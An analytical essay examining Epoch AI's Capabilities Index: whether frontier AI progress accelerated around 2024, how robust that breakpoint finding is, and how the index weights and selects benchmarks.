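Here t is the release date in years and τ (tau) is the breakpoint. The frontier gains b points a year before τ and b + c points a year after it. Epoch tried 5,000 possible breakpoints, leaving out the earliest and latest tenths of the dates, and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. To estimate uncertainty, it drew bootstrap samples of the models, found the record-setters in each sample and refitted the lines.

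| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The whole interval for the ratio is above 1, so the analysis supports some speed-up, but its size and date are both very uncertain.

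Epoch later corrected how it fitted the two lines. It had fitted them one after the other and shifted the second to meet the first, which can make the second line fit the data worse than necessary. Fitting both together changed the slopes by about 0.1 points a year and moved the break by one day from 9 April.

Ho and colleagues had already found a similar break in the original paper's data. They estimated that progress averaged 0.352 raw units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after, or about 8.4 and 16.4 points. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the factor of 2 they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration. The two results agree closely, but they rely on largely the same benchmark scores and the same kind of fit, so the second adds little independent evidence.

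The conclusion that AI progress roughly doubled in speed depends on four premises:

- The change in slope is real and not a product of chance or of the curve Epoch chose.
- The years before the break are a fair baseline.
- A point means the same thing before and after the break.
- The speed-up extends beyond the skills that the benchmarks mostly test.

### Whether the break could be chance

Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, because setting c to zero turns them into a single line. Epoch therefore compared the fits using AIC and BIC, which penalize each additional number that a fit estimates. Lower values are better. AIC is

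AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

where n is the number of records, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of estimated values. BIC replaces 2k with k ln(n), a heavier penalty when n is 17. The joined lines reduced the sum of squared errors from 237 to 138. Their AIC was 43.6, against 48.8 for the single line, and their BIC was 47.0 against 50.4. By Epoch's calculation, the evidence favours the joined lines by a factor of 13.5 according to AIC and 5.7 according to BIC.

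AIC penalizes extra parameters too little when there are few data points. The standard correction adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), which is 0.9 for the single line and 3.3 for the joined lines. This shrinks the gap between their scores from 5.2 to 2.7 and the factor of 13.5 to about 4, which is still evidence for a break, but weak evidence.

Even the corrected figure probably overstates the evidence for a speedup, because Epoch searched for the date when it began. Such a search will usually find some date that looks like a turning point just because of a random run of good or bad releases. AIC counts the date as one ordinary estimated number, which doesn't fully correct for the search. When Ho and colleagues ran a similar search on simulated data with no acceleration, it found one 38% of the time on average.

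Epoch also resampled the 17 records 2,000 times. The joined lines had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one or two records. The 90% figure isn't the probability that the break is real, because every sample reuses the same 17 models and the same search.

The December analysis compared the joined lines only with a straight line, and Epoch left testing smooth exponential growth for later work. The next table adds two alternatives, fitted to the same 17 records. One is a quadratic curve, on which progress speeds up gradually. The other has two separate lines, with a jump between them when OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

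| Curve | Numbers estimated | AIC | Corrected AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 49.6 |
| Quadratic curve | 3 | 46.1 | 47.9 |
| Two joined lines, break in April 2024 | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Two separate lines, jump in September 2024 | 4 | 43.0 | 46.3 |

All three accelerating curves do better than the straight line, and their corrected AICs are within 2 points of each other. On the quadratic curve, the yearly gain rises steadily from 6 points in late 2021 to 16 in late 2025, with no break. The separate lines have slopes of 8.3 and 13.5 points a year, with a jump of 4.7 points between them. Their AIC is somewhat too low because the date of the jump was chosen in hindsight. If we count that date as a fifth estimated parameter, their corrected AIC rises to 50.4, which is worse than the straight line's.

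So the 17 records favour faster progress in the later years, but they don't show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI returned to the question in April 2026 with a better test. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared how well eight curves predicted later models.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
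| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant for each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two joined lines | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a pace that depends on p |
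| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

Epoch applied the curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2.

For the ECI, Epoch tested each curve using expanding-window validation. It fitted the curve to the records up to June 2024, predicted the following six months, then added the next record and repeated the process until the data ran out. A curve with too many adjustable numbers tends to do badly on this test, because closely fitting the quirks of past models doesn't help to predict new ones.

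Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, because frequent small upgrades can make a developer's progress appear faster. One version used only models that set a new record, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score available on each day, either held flat between records or rising steadily from one to the next. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

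Splitting models into reasoning and non-reasoning gave the best predictions across the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, and their scores then rose about two to three times as fast as those of non-reasoning models. These three results overlap, however, because many of the same models appear in all of them, and benchmarks such as FrontierMath are used in both the mathematics index and the ECI.

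The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. Epoch chose the two groups knowing that reasoning models had turned out to be important. A forecaster in October 2024 would have had to decide to give reasoning models a separate trend line after seeing only one or two of them.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its data best. Epoch suggests this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent training. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the analysis could easily miss a real change in speed.

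For each measure, several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the best one. Epoch compared the curves by leaving out one observation, or one block of days, at a time. A curve counted among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Too many curves met this threshold for Epoch to settle on one growth rate.

This is because the curves are very similar over a few years. When we extend the fits to the 17 December records, the joined lines predict a frontier score of 169.4 on 9 November 2026 and the quadratic predicts 171.1. This 1.7-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty in a single leading model's score. The predictions for the end of 2028 are 203 and 218, so the choice of curve greatly affects forecasts even though it hardly affects the fit to past data.

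Some curves that fit past data predict a slowdown. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's time horizons with two S-shaped components, one for base models and one for reasoning. Growth in the base component stops speeding up in November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning models came out. Reasoning provides most of the later gains, and the paper predicts that these will also level off soon unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

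METR objects to fitting S-curves to its data because the growth hasn't yet slowed. When only the rising part of an S-curve is visible, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. METR's later results also count against an early plateau, since it found in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Even so, the paper and Epoch both attribute much of the recent progress to reasoning models.

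### Which years to compare with

The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the slow period before it, which makes almost any later rate look fast. In the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026, the frontier rose by only 0.3 points in almost a year, from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024.

The December analysis added older models to avoid relying on that year alone, but only six of its 17 records came before the break, and four of those six appeared within 14 weeks. Those four were DeepMind's Gopher, Google's GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and Nvidia, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Their scores run from 104.0 in December 2021 to 118.6 in March 2022.

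Part of this steep rise comes from where the data begin. Gopher counts as a record only because it is the first model in the set. After GPT-3.5, the frontier gained 7.2 points in the year to GPT-4 and 0.8 in the year to Claude 3 Opus, using the December scores. The baseline of 8.3 points a year therefore averages three very different periods.

The next table shows what happens if we keep the break on 8 April 2024 but start the data later.

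| First model included | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (December 2021) | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |

Without the models from before 2023, the earlier rate falls by two-thirds, while the later one hardly changes. Epoch says that leaving these models out doesn't substantially change its conclusions. That is true of its conclusion that progress sped up, but the estimated size of the speed-up does change substantially.

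The old scores are also very uncertain. Gopher's 90% interval runs from 82 to 110 and Megatron-Turing's from 94 to 127. If the three oldest models were really 10 points weaker than estimated, the two rates would be 11.9 and 15.0, so the second would be only 1.3 times the first. If they were 5 points stronger, the rates would be 6.6 and 15.7, a ratio of 2.4. Both changes would keep the models' scores within their published intervals. Epoch's description of its bootstrap suggests that it changed which models were in the data but kept their scores fixed. If so, Epoch's interval for the ratio leaves out this source of error.

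GPT-4 may also have been unusually far ahead of its time, and the slow year may have followed because nobody else had caught up. In that case, it makes sense to average the slow year with the burst of progress that ended it. From GPT-4 to o1 (December 2024), the frontier gained 9.3 points a year in the September scores. From o1 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), it gained 13.4 points a year. By this comparison, progress sped up by a factor of 1.4.

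Looking at developers separately supports this explanation. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that the speed-up in the overall frontier came from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024. Epoch's September scores for a leading model from each developer at three dates allow a rough check.

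| Developer | Models compared | Points a year to mid-2024 | Points a year to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.2 | 16.6 |
| Google | PaLM 2-L, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5 | 17.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.1 | 14.0 |

OpenAI's rate of improvement increased more than sevenfold, but Google's and Anthropic's increased by only 30% to 40%. The flat baseline therefore came mostly from OpenAI. Its competitors were improving quickly in 2023, but they were so far behind GPT-4 that their gains didn't raise the frontier.

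These rates depend on the choice of models, and a developer that is catching up can copy methods that others have already shown to work. Google's and Anthropic's early gains may therefore overstate how fast the field was advancing. A speed-up by a factor between 1.3 (this comparison) and 1.85 (Epoch's) seems more plausible to me than one of 3 or 6.

### Whether a point means the same before and after

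Changing the scale's starting point or units doesn't affect the ratio of two rates, but a nonlinear conversion can. Suppose the frontier rises from 120 to 128 in one year and from 135 to 150 in a later year.

| Scale | Gain in the earlier year | Gain in the later year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 8 | 15 | 1.9 |
| Twice the ECI, plus 100 | 16 | 30 | 1.9 |
| 1 at ECI 130, doubling every 10 points | 0.37 | 2.59 | 7.0 |
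| Base-2 logarithm of (ECI − 110) | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.8 |

All four scales rank the models identically, but the speed-up turns into a slowdown on the last one. Any steadily rising trend becomes a straight line under some conversion. So the claim that progress sped up depends on Epoch's assumption that equal steps on the ECI are comparable.

This objection is weaker against a sharp break than against a gradual one. To remove a break in April 2024, the conversion would have to shrink points by nearly half just above 127, the frontier score at the time. If the ECI were stretched that way, every developer's models should appear to speed up sharply as they passed 127. Google's and Anthropic's models passed it in 2024, and their progress sped up only modestly. The scale may be somewhat stretched there, but probably not enough to explain the whole change.

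A change in the tests is harder to rule out. If the benchmarks added after 2024 mostly tested multi-step reasoning, the index would have started to give more weight to the skill that developers were improving fastest. Part of the measured speed-up would then reflect a change in what the index measures.

### Reasoning models as the cause

Epoch links the speed-up to reasoning models and to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that leads to success. But the dates fit this explanation poorly, because OpenAI released the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, five months after the best estimate of when the speed-up began and more than three weeks after the end of the 90% interval.

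Requiring the two lines to meet can explain the mismatch. Epoch's September 2026 line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line and is steeper by 7.8 points a year. Extended backwards, it meets the other line 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024. A fit that doesn't allow jumps can therefore show a jump in September 2024 as a bend several months earlier.

An apparent dating error in the December data makes less difference. Those data list Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a release date of 24 May 2024. Epoch's September table lists two versions, one from May that scored 127.2 and one from 24 September that scored 132.7, so the December data seem to combine the later version's score with the earlier version's date. Removing that entry makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet a record-setter in June, moves the best break only about five weeks later, and raises the ratio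 to 2.0.

Some evidence also suggests that progress sped up before reasoning models arrived. Excluding GPT-4, frontier non-reasoning models gained 10.8 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.5. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year, about 30% faster, in addition to their initial jump. However, half of those non-reasoning models came out after o1-mini, and their developers may already have used some of the same training methods as reasoning models.

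Epoch doesn't claim to have isolated a single cause. In its April report, it notes that several changes came within a few months of each other: developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and used more computing power when answering. Benchmark scores alone can't show how much each change contributed, because the same models usually had all three.

Comparing developers that adopted the methods at different times could provide better evidence. nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, and suggests this was because Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. In Epoch's September scores, the score of Anthropic's best model rose about 23 points a year between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, compared with 14 in the preceding period. But Anthropic had already released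 a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so this explanation works only if the scale of the training mattered more than its first use.

A different explanation for the later speed-up is that AI systems had begun to help with AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a METR assessment which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, the fast period in Epoch's December analysis. This explanation is much less plausible for the 2024 change, because AI systems were far less able to do research work then.

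### METR's time horizons

Epoch ran a similar breakpoint analysis on METR's time horizons and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024. This is smaller than the 85% speed-up in the ECI but within that estimate's interval, which starts at 30%. The breakpoint is half a year later than the ECI's and much closer to the release of the first reasoning models.

METR runs its own tests and measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so its data can reveal errors specific to Epoch's collection of benchmarks. But the evidence is only partly independent, because both measures rely on many of the same models and use a logistic curve, and METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where developers have concentrated much of their training.

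METR's data show the same slow year. In METR's January 2026 estimates, the time horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version. The stall therefore probably isn't an artefact of the ECI. But METR's data can't solve the baseline problem either, because any comparison with 2023 still uses an unusually slow period as its baseline.

The estimated speed also depends on the choice of tasks. The table shows how long horizons took to double, as measured with METR's old and new task sets.

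| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is the same partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. With either set of tasks, horizons have doubled faster in recent years, which is evidence of a real acceleration. But changing the tasks alone raised the rate since 2023 by about a quarter, so a measured speed-up of 40% is not much larger than what a change of tasks can produce.

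### Beyond mathematics and programming

Epoch warns that the three measures that show clear acceleration focus on mathematics and programming. These fields suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check many of the answers, so training can reward a correct proof or a working program repair without a person reading it. Legal strategy and management advice are much harder to judge, and progress there may not have sped up as much.

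The ECI covers more fields than these, but Ho and colleagues say their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Faster progress in those fields could therefore speed up the whole index even if progress elsewhere continued at its old pace. For example, if the fields that sped up made up 60% of the index and went from 8 to 20 points a year, while the rest stayed at 8, a simple weighted average would rise from 8 to 15.2 points a year, which is almost exactly the change Epoch found.

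METR's evidence is mixed. It found similar exponential trends in time horizons in other fields, although the horizons themselves were very different. This suggests that progress is fairly broad, but it doesn't show that the other fields sped up in 2024. METR also found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged the overall quality of their work than when a program checked it.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A constant gap would be compatible with any speed-up, because dividing every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much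 more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. Those months come long after the 2024 break, so they don't test it directly, but they are a reason not to assume that faster gains on benchmarks bring equally fast gains in everyday work.

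## Which benchmarks count, and for how much

Epoch AI says that the index gives more weight to benchmarks that carry "the most signal". The fit determines how much signal each one carries, and nobody at Epoch sets the weights directly. The weights are very unequal, and we can work them out from the equations of the Bayesian model. But Epoch does influence the scores by choosing which benchmarks to include.

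### How much one score counts

A benchmark score is good evidence of a model's capability if the expected score rises steeply with capability and the actual score varies little for other reasons. Fisher information combines the two by dividing the square of the curve's steepness by the variance of the score. In Epoch's model the steepness is αμ(1 − μ), where α is the benchmark's slope and μ is the expected score. The variance is 4σ_b²μ(1 − μ), where σ_b is the benchmark's noise level. One score therefore contains information of

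[αμ(1 − μ)]² / [4σ_b²μ(1 − μ)] = α²μ(1 − μ)/(4σ_b²)

This is approximate because the amount of scatter also depends on capability, which provides a little more information. Information from independent scores adds up, so a score's weight in the estimate is roughly its share of the total information.

Doubling a benchmark's slope or halving its noise quadruples its weight. The factor μ(1 − μ) is largest when the expected score is 50% and shrinks towards zero as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%.

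ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. If their noise levels are equal, a score near 50% on ARC-AGI counts (0.21/0.08)², or about 7, times as much as one on WeirdML. If a model's ARC-AGI score alone implies a capability of 144 and its WeirdML score alone implies 152, the weighted estimate is 145, compared with a simple average of 148.

The ratio changes with the model's capability:

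| Model's ECI | ARC-AGI's weight divided by WeirdML's |
|---|---|
| 120 | 0.3 |
| 130 | 1.4 |
| 145.4 | 6.9 |
| 160 | 1.6 |
| 174 | 0.2 |

ARC-AGI counts for more than WeirdML only when a model's score is within about 18 points of ARC-AGI's difficulty. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174, and a model that strong should get over 99% on ARC-AGI, so WeirdML counts about five times as much for it.

Epoch AI also says that harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability. That is true for the leading models, which get nearly everything right on easier tests. But for a model with an ECI of 100, GSM8K is far more informative than FrontierMath.

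Even hard tests stop being useful quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skills. Both benchmarks are in the index. When a model's expected score is 98%, its result counts only 8% as much as it would at 50%.

Under the least-squares method that Epoch used until November 2026, the figure would have been 0.6%. That method assumed equal scatter everywhere on the curve, so a score's weight depended on the square of μ(1 − μ). The change therefore gave more weight to scores near the top and bottom of each benchmark. It also let weights depend on each benchmark's noise, which the old method assumed was the same for all benchmarks.

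Epoch's formula doesn't include the number of questions in a benchmark. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) gives the information from a single question marked right or wrong as α²p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. Epoch's formula divides this by 4σ_b², so a benchmark with a noise level of 0.10 counts as 1/(4 × 0.01), or 25, independent questions. At that noise level, the mock AIME would count as much as MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 16,000 questions.

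New benchmarks usually start with less weight than the formula gives, because their difficulty is uncertain. A mid-range score on ARC-AGI measures a model's capability relative to the benchmark's difficulty to within about 1.9 points. If that difficulty were uncertain by 3 points, the total uncertainty would be √(1.9² + 3²), or 3.6 points, and the score would have less than a third of the weight the formula gives.

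### Why unusual benchmarks count for less

Epoch's fit gives each AI model a single capability number, so any other difference between models counts as noise. Suppose scores on an image test vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and some models are also especially good or bad with images, which adds variation with a standard deviation of about 12 points. The combined noise is √(5² + 12²), or 13 points, so the test gets about a seventh of the weight it would get if chance were the only source of noise.

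"Signal" here means agreement with the other benchmarks, so a mediocre test that ranks models in the usual order can get much more weight than an accurate test of a rare skill. When Epoch AI compared the index with individual benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.90 and the lowest was 0.46. These correlations are high partly because each benchmark helps determine the index.

Whether a benchmark looks unusual depends on the other benchmarks in the collection. If Epoch added ten image tests, models' skill with images would have more influence on their capability scores. Image tests would then fit the scores better and appear less noisy, while programming tests would appear noisier. Adding similar benchmarks therefore increases a field's weight both because the field has more benchmarks and because those benchmarks appear less noisy.

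Adding maths tests to the index raises the score of a model that is better at maths than at other subjects. For example, a model that performs at a level of 160 in mathematics and 150 in everything else would score 152 on two maths tests and eight others, if all were equally informative. With ten maths tests and the same eight others, it would score 155.6.

Ho and colleagues point out that even an arbitrary split has this effect. Dividing a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty almost doubles its weight, although the questions and answers stay the same. The total weight wouldn't change if the noise came only from the limited number of questions, because each half would be noisier. But suppose a 400-question test has a noise level of 0.10. At a score of 50%, the limited number of questions contributes noise of only 0.025, so each half has a noise level of about 0.103, and together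 the halves count 1.9 times as much as the original. Using answers to individual questions could avoid the problem, but such data don't exist for many benchmarks.

### What the collection contains

The next table groups Epoch AI's 59 benchmarks roughly by subject. The last column leaves out the 14 tests with developer-reported scores, most of them old and saturated. It also leaves out the two old versions of FrontierMath, which Epoch ignores for any model tested on the new versions.

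| Field | All benchmarks | Newer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Programming and machine learning | 11 | 11 |
| Language, common sense and long texts | 11 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 8 | 5 |
| Knowledge and science questions | 8 | 3 |
| Office work and computer use | 7 | 7 |
| Puzzles and games | 6 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 1 |
| Images | 2 | 2 |
| Creative writing | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 59 | 43 |

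The full collection has 19 benchmarks in mathematics and programming and 19 in language and knowledge. Among the newer benchmarks, 16 are in mathematics and programming and 7 are in language and knowledge. A 2023 model's score therefore depends mostly on questions about language and general knowledge, while a 2026 model's score depends much more on programming, mathematics and office work. Comparing the two models assumes that all these tests measure the same ability.

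Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It makes an exception for the old developer-reported tests, which it added to cover a wider range of difficulty. The criteria can conflict. A new test of legal work may be valuable and unsaturated, but if few developers have tried it, it helps little in comparing models.

Scores also have to lie between 0 and 1, so Epoch leaves out Elo-type ratings such as those of WebDev Arena, where people vote on which of two models built the better website. An Elo rating has no maximum, so Epoch's S-curve can't describe it. This rule excludes much of the evidence about which models people prefer to use.

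The collection also changes quickly. It had 39 benchmarks at launch, and Epoch AI's overview of the index gives the number as 41. Five of the original paper's benchmarks are no longer on Epoch's list, including VideoMME, which tests video understanding. The paper's collection had three tests mainly about images or video, while the current one is much larger but has only two.

Composite indices that use different benchmarks can rate the same models differently. In mid-September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the ECI. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which uses different tests, the two performed about equally well, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. That gap is close to the uncertainty in the ECI, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but someone choosing between the models would get different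 advice from the two indices.

The forum post *General capability* argues more broadly that the ECI measures a tendency to get high scores on benchmarks, and that the benchmarks depend on the models. Researchers write new tests after seeing what current models can and can't do, and they tend to abandon tests that have become too easy. This description is fair, but the practice doesn't bias the index in an obvious direction, because a collection of tests that current models fail can make models look weak now and fast-improving later.

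### Flattering scores, tuning and specialists

Developers choose which results to publish and can choose settings that suit their models. Epoch's own tests and the independent leaderboards help because they report results whether or not they are flattering.

Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, with an uncertainty of 3 percentage points. Epoch attributes such gaps to differences in settings, which developers often don't describe in full.

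Correcting for guessing on four-option questions changes the two scores to 53% and 40%. If GPQA Diamond's slope is between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, this difference amounts to 3 to 7 ECI points on that test. For a model with seven equally informative scores, using the higher score would raise its ECI by at most 1 point. The error would be larger if the developer had supplied most of the scores.

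Selective reporting is more likely to have inflated the scores of early models, because the tests with developer-reported scores are mostly old ones. Inflated early scores would make long-run progress look slightly slower than it was. If selective reporting had raised GPT-4's score by 2 points, for example, the frontier's true average gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 would be 11.8 points a year instead of 11.2.

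Tuning is harder to deal with, because a model tuned to a benchmark does well no matter who runs the test. Ho and colleagues found a gap of about 3 ECI points between benchmarks that large developers report and those they don't, but it could be due to chance.

A constant amount of tuning would raise every score without changing the rate of progress. If tuning added 1 point to the best models of late 2024 and 3 points to those of mid-2026, it would account for about 1 of the 14 points a year that Epoch measured. Tuning could explain most of the trend only if its effect grew by many points every year on most benchmarks, which seems unlikely, particularly for benchmarks whose questions are private.

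Differences between developers are a bigger concern. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight models benefit more from tuning. If scores rise 14 points a year and tuning gives open-weight models an extra 3 points, it would hide about two and a half months of their lag. By comparison, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in cybersecurity.

Specialised models can score lower than much smaller general models. In Epoch AI's September scores, DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from 2023, has 95.6, while Llama 2-7B, a general model with about a fifth as many parameters, has 98.4. Epoch accepts this result because the index measures breadth, so a low score is no reason to reject a programming model for programming.

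### Whether one number is enough

Some differences between models follow a pattern that one number can't describe, such as the Claude models' mix of strong programming and weaker image skills. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which named this pattern, used principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains.

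The first component captured about half the variation. All its weights were positive, and the largest were similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. A model with a high value on this component does well on nearly every benchmark.

The remaining half isn't all evidence of other abilities, because much of it is noise. To find out how much, Epoch compared the components with those from random data of the same shape. The second component was barely larger than chance would produce, and the later ones were no larger. These are its biggest weights:

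| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | In the current index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 | Yes |
| OSUniverse | Using desktop software | 0.37 | No |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 | No |
| OSWorld | Using desktop software | 0.35 | Yes |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 | No |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from images | −0.28 | Yes |
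| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 | Yes |

The five models with the highest values on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The statistical evidence for this component is weak, but such a clear split by developer would be unlikely to arise by chance, and it matches Anthropic's known focus on programming and on agents, which carry out long tasks on their own.

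The method may also understate how many abilities there are. Most models had no scores on most of the tests, so Epoch filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models. This tends to smooth out a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. The analysis included only models with at least eight scores, and with so few models it could easily miss a small component.

A strong first component can arise in two ways, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things. Both cases would produce much the same benchmark scores.

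If the ability is deep, a model with an ECI score of 174 should also be good at tasks that no benchmark covers. If it is contingent, the score mostly reflects what developers have worked on, and the model may be no better than older ones at other tasks. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's work on programming didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It regards developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, though that isn't conclusive.

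One way to test this is to predict how models will do on tasks left out of the fit. Krumdick and colleagues ran 65 models on the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, so their data had no gaps. They compared a one-ability version of item response theory with one that had a general ability and several narrower ones. Given a new model's answers to only 16 questions, the version with several abilities predicted that model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points, and did better than the one-ability version.

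The small error shows that a few general abilities explain much of the models' performance, though the comparison shows that one ability isn't quite enough. But Krumdick and colleagues divided the tasks at random, so they could be predicting a model's performance on a task from a benchmark it had already tried. Predicting performance on a new kind of work would be harder. Their main analysis also excluded reasoning models, which now hold all the top places on the ECI.

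### Separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

Epoch publishes domain indices that show where a model is stronger or weaker than its general score. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a maths ECI of 160 does as well on maths tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch calculates a domain score only if the model has results between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that domain. Astra's 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would not count towards this minimum, so saturation can soon leave the best models with too few useful tests.

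In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude models did better in software and worse in mathematics than their general scores implied. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores.

The domain indices can't show whether one field is advancing faster than another, because Epoch AI reuses the difficulties and slopes from the general fit. For example, if two models with ECIs of 140 and 150 score 27% and 73% on a maths test, the fit gives the test a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, and the maths index puts the models at 140 and 150. If the models were twice as far apart in mathematics, they would score 12% and 88%, but the fit would double the slope to 0.4 and the maths index would still put them at 140 and 150.

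The general index reveals very little about cybersecurity skill, which matters a great deal for safety, because it includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch had to add 34 of them, which it fits together with the general benchmarks using the older least-squares method. Some models, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have enough results for a cybersecurity score but no general ECI.

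### Four skills instead of one

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-skill version of the index goes further and lets the data determine the skills. Each benchmark has four positive weights that state how much it depends on each skill. The lab named the skills after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

| Skill | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT |
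| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry and biology questions, GPQA and FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro and other tests with long tasks |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ |

The fourth skill matters most for long-run trends. The ECI rates 2023 models largely on older question-answering tests and 2026 models largely on newer ones. If the two groups of tests measure different skills, part of the gap between the models reflects a change in what is being measured. The four-skill version can't show how large that part is. No models released after mid-2024 had scores on the eight tests that most purely define the older skill, so the version's estimates of that skill for recent models come mainly from its assumptions.

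For the other three skills, the frontier showed no sign of slowing. Progress in agentic capabilities even seemed to speed up with the latest releases. This agrees with the general trend in the ECI, but the two results rely on many of the same scores.

Repeated runs produced different sets of skills, even when human experts were required to score at least as high as less skilled people on every skill. The runs produced the same set only after the lab added its assumption about improvement within families of models. In a version with three skills, they still produced different sets under both assumptions.

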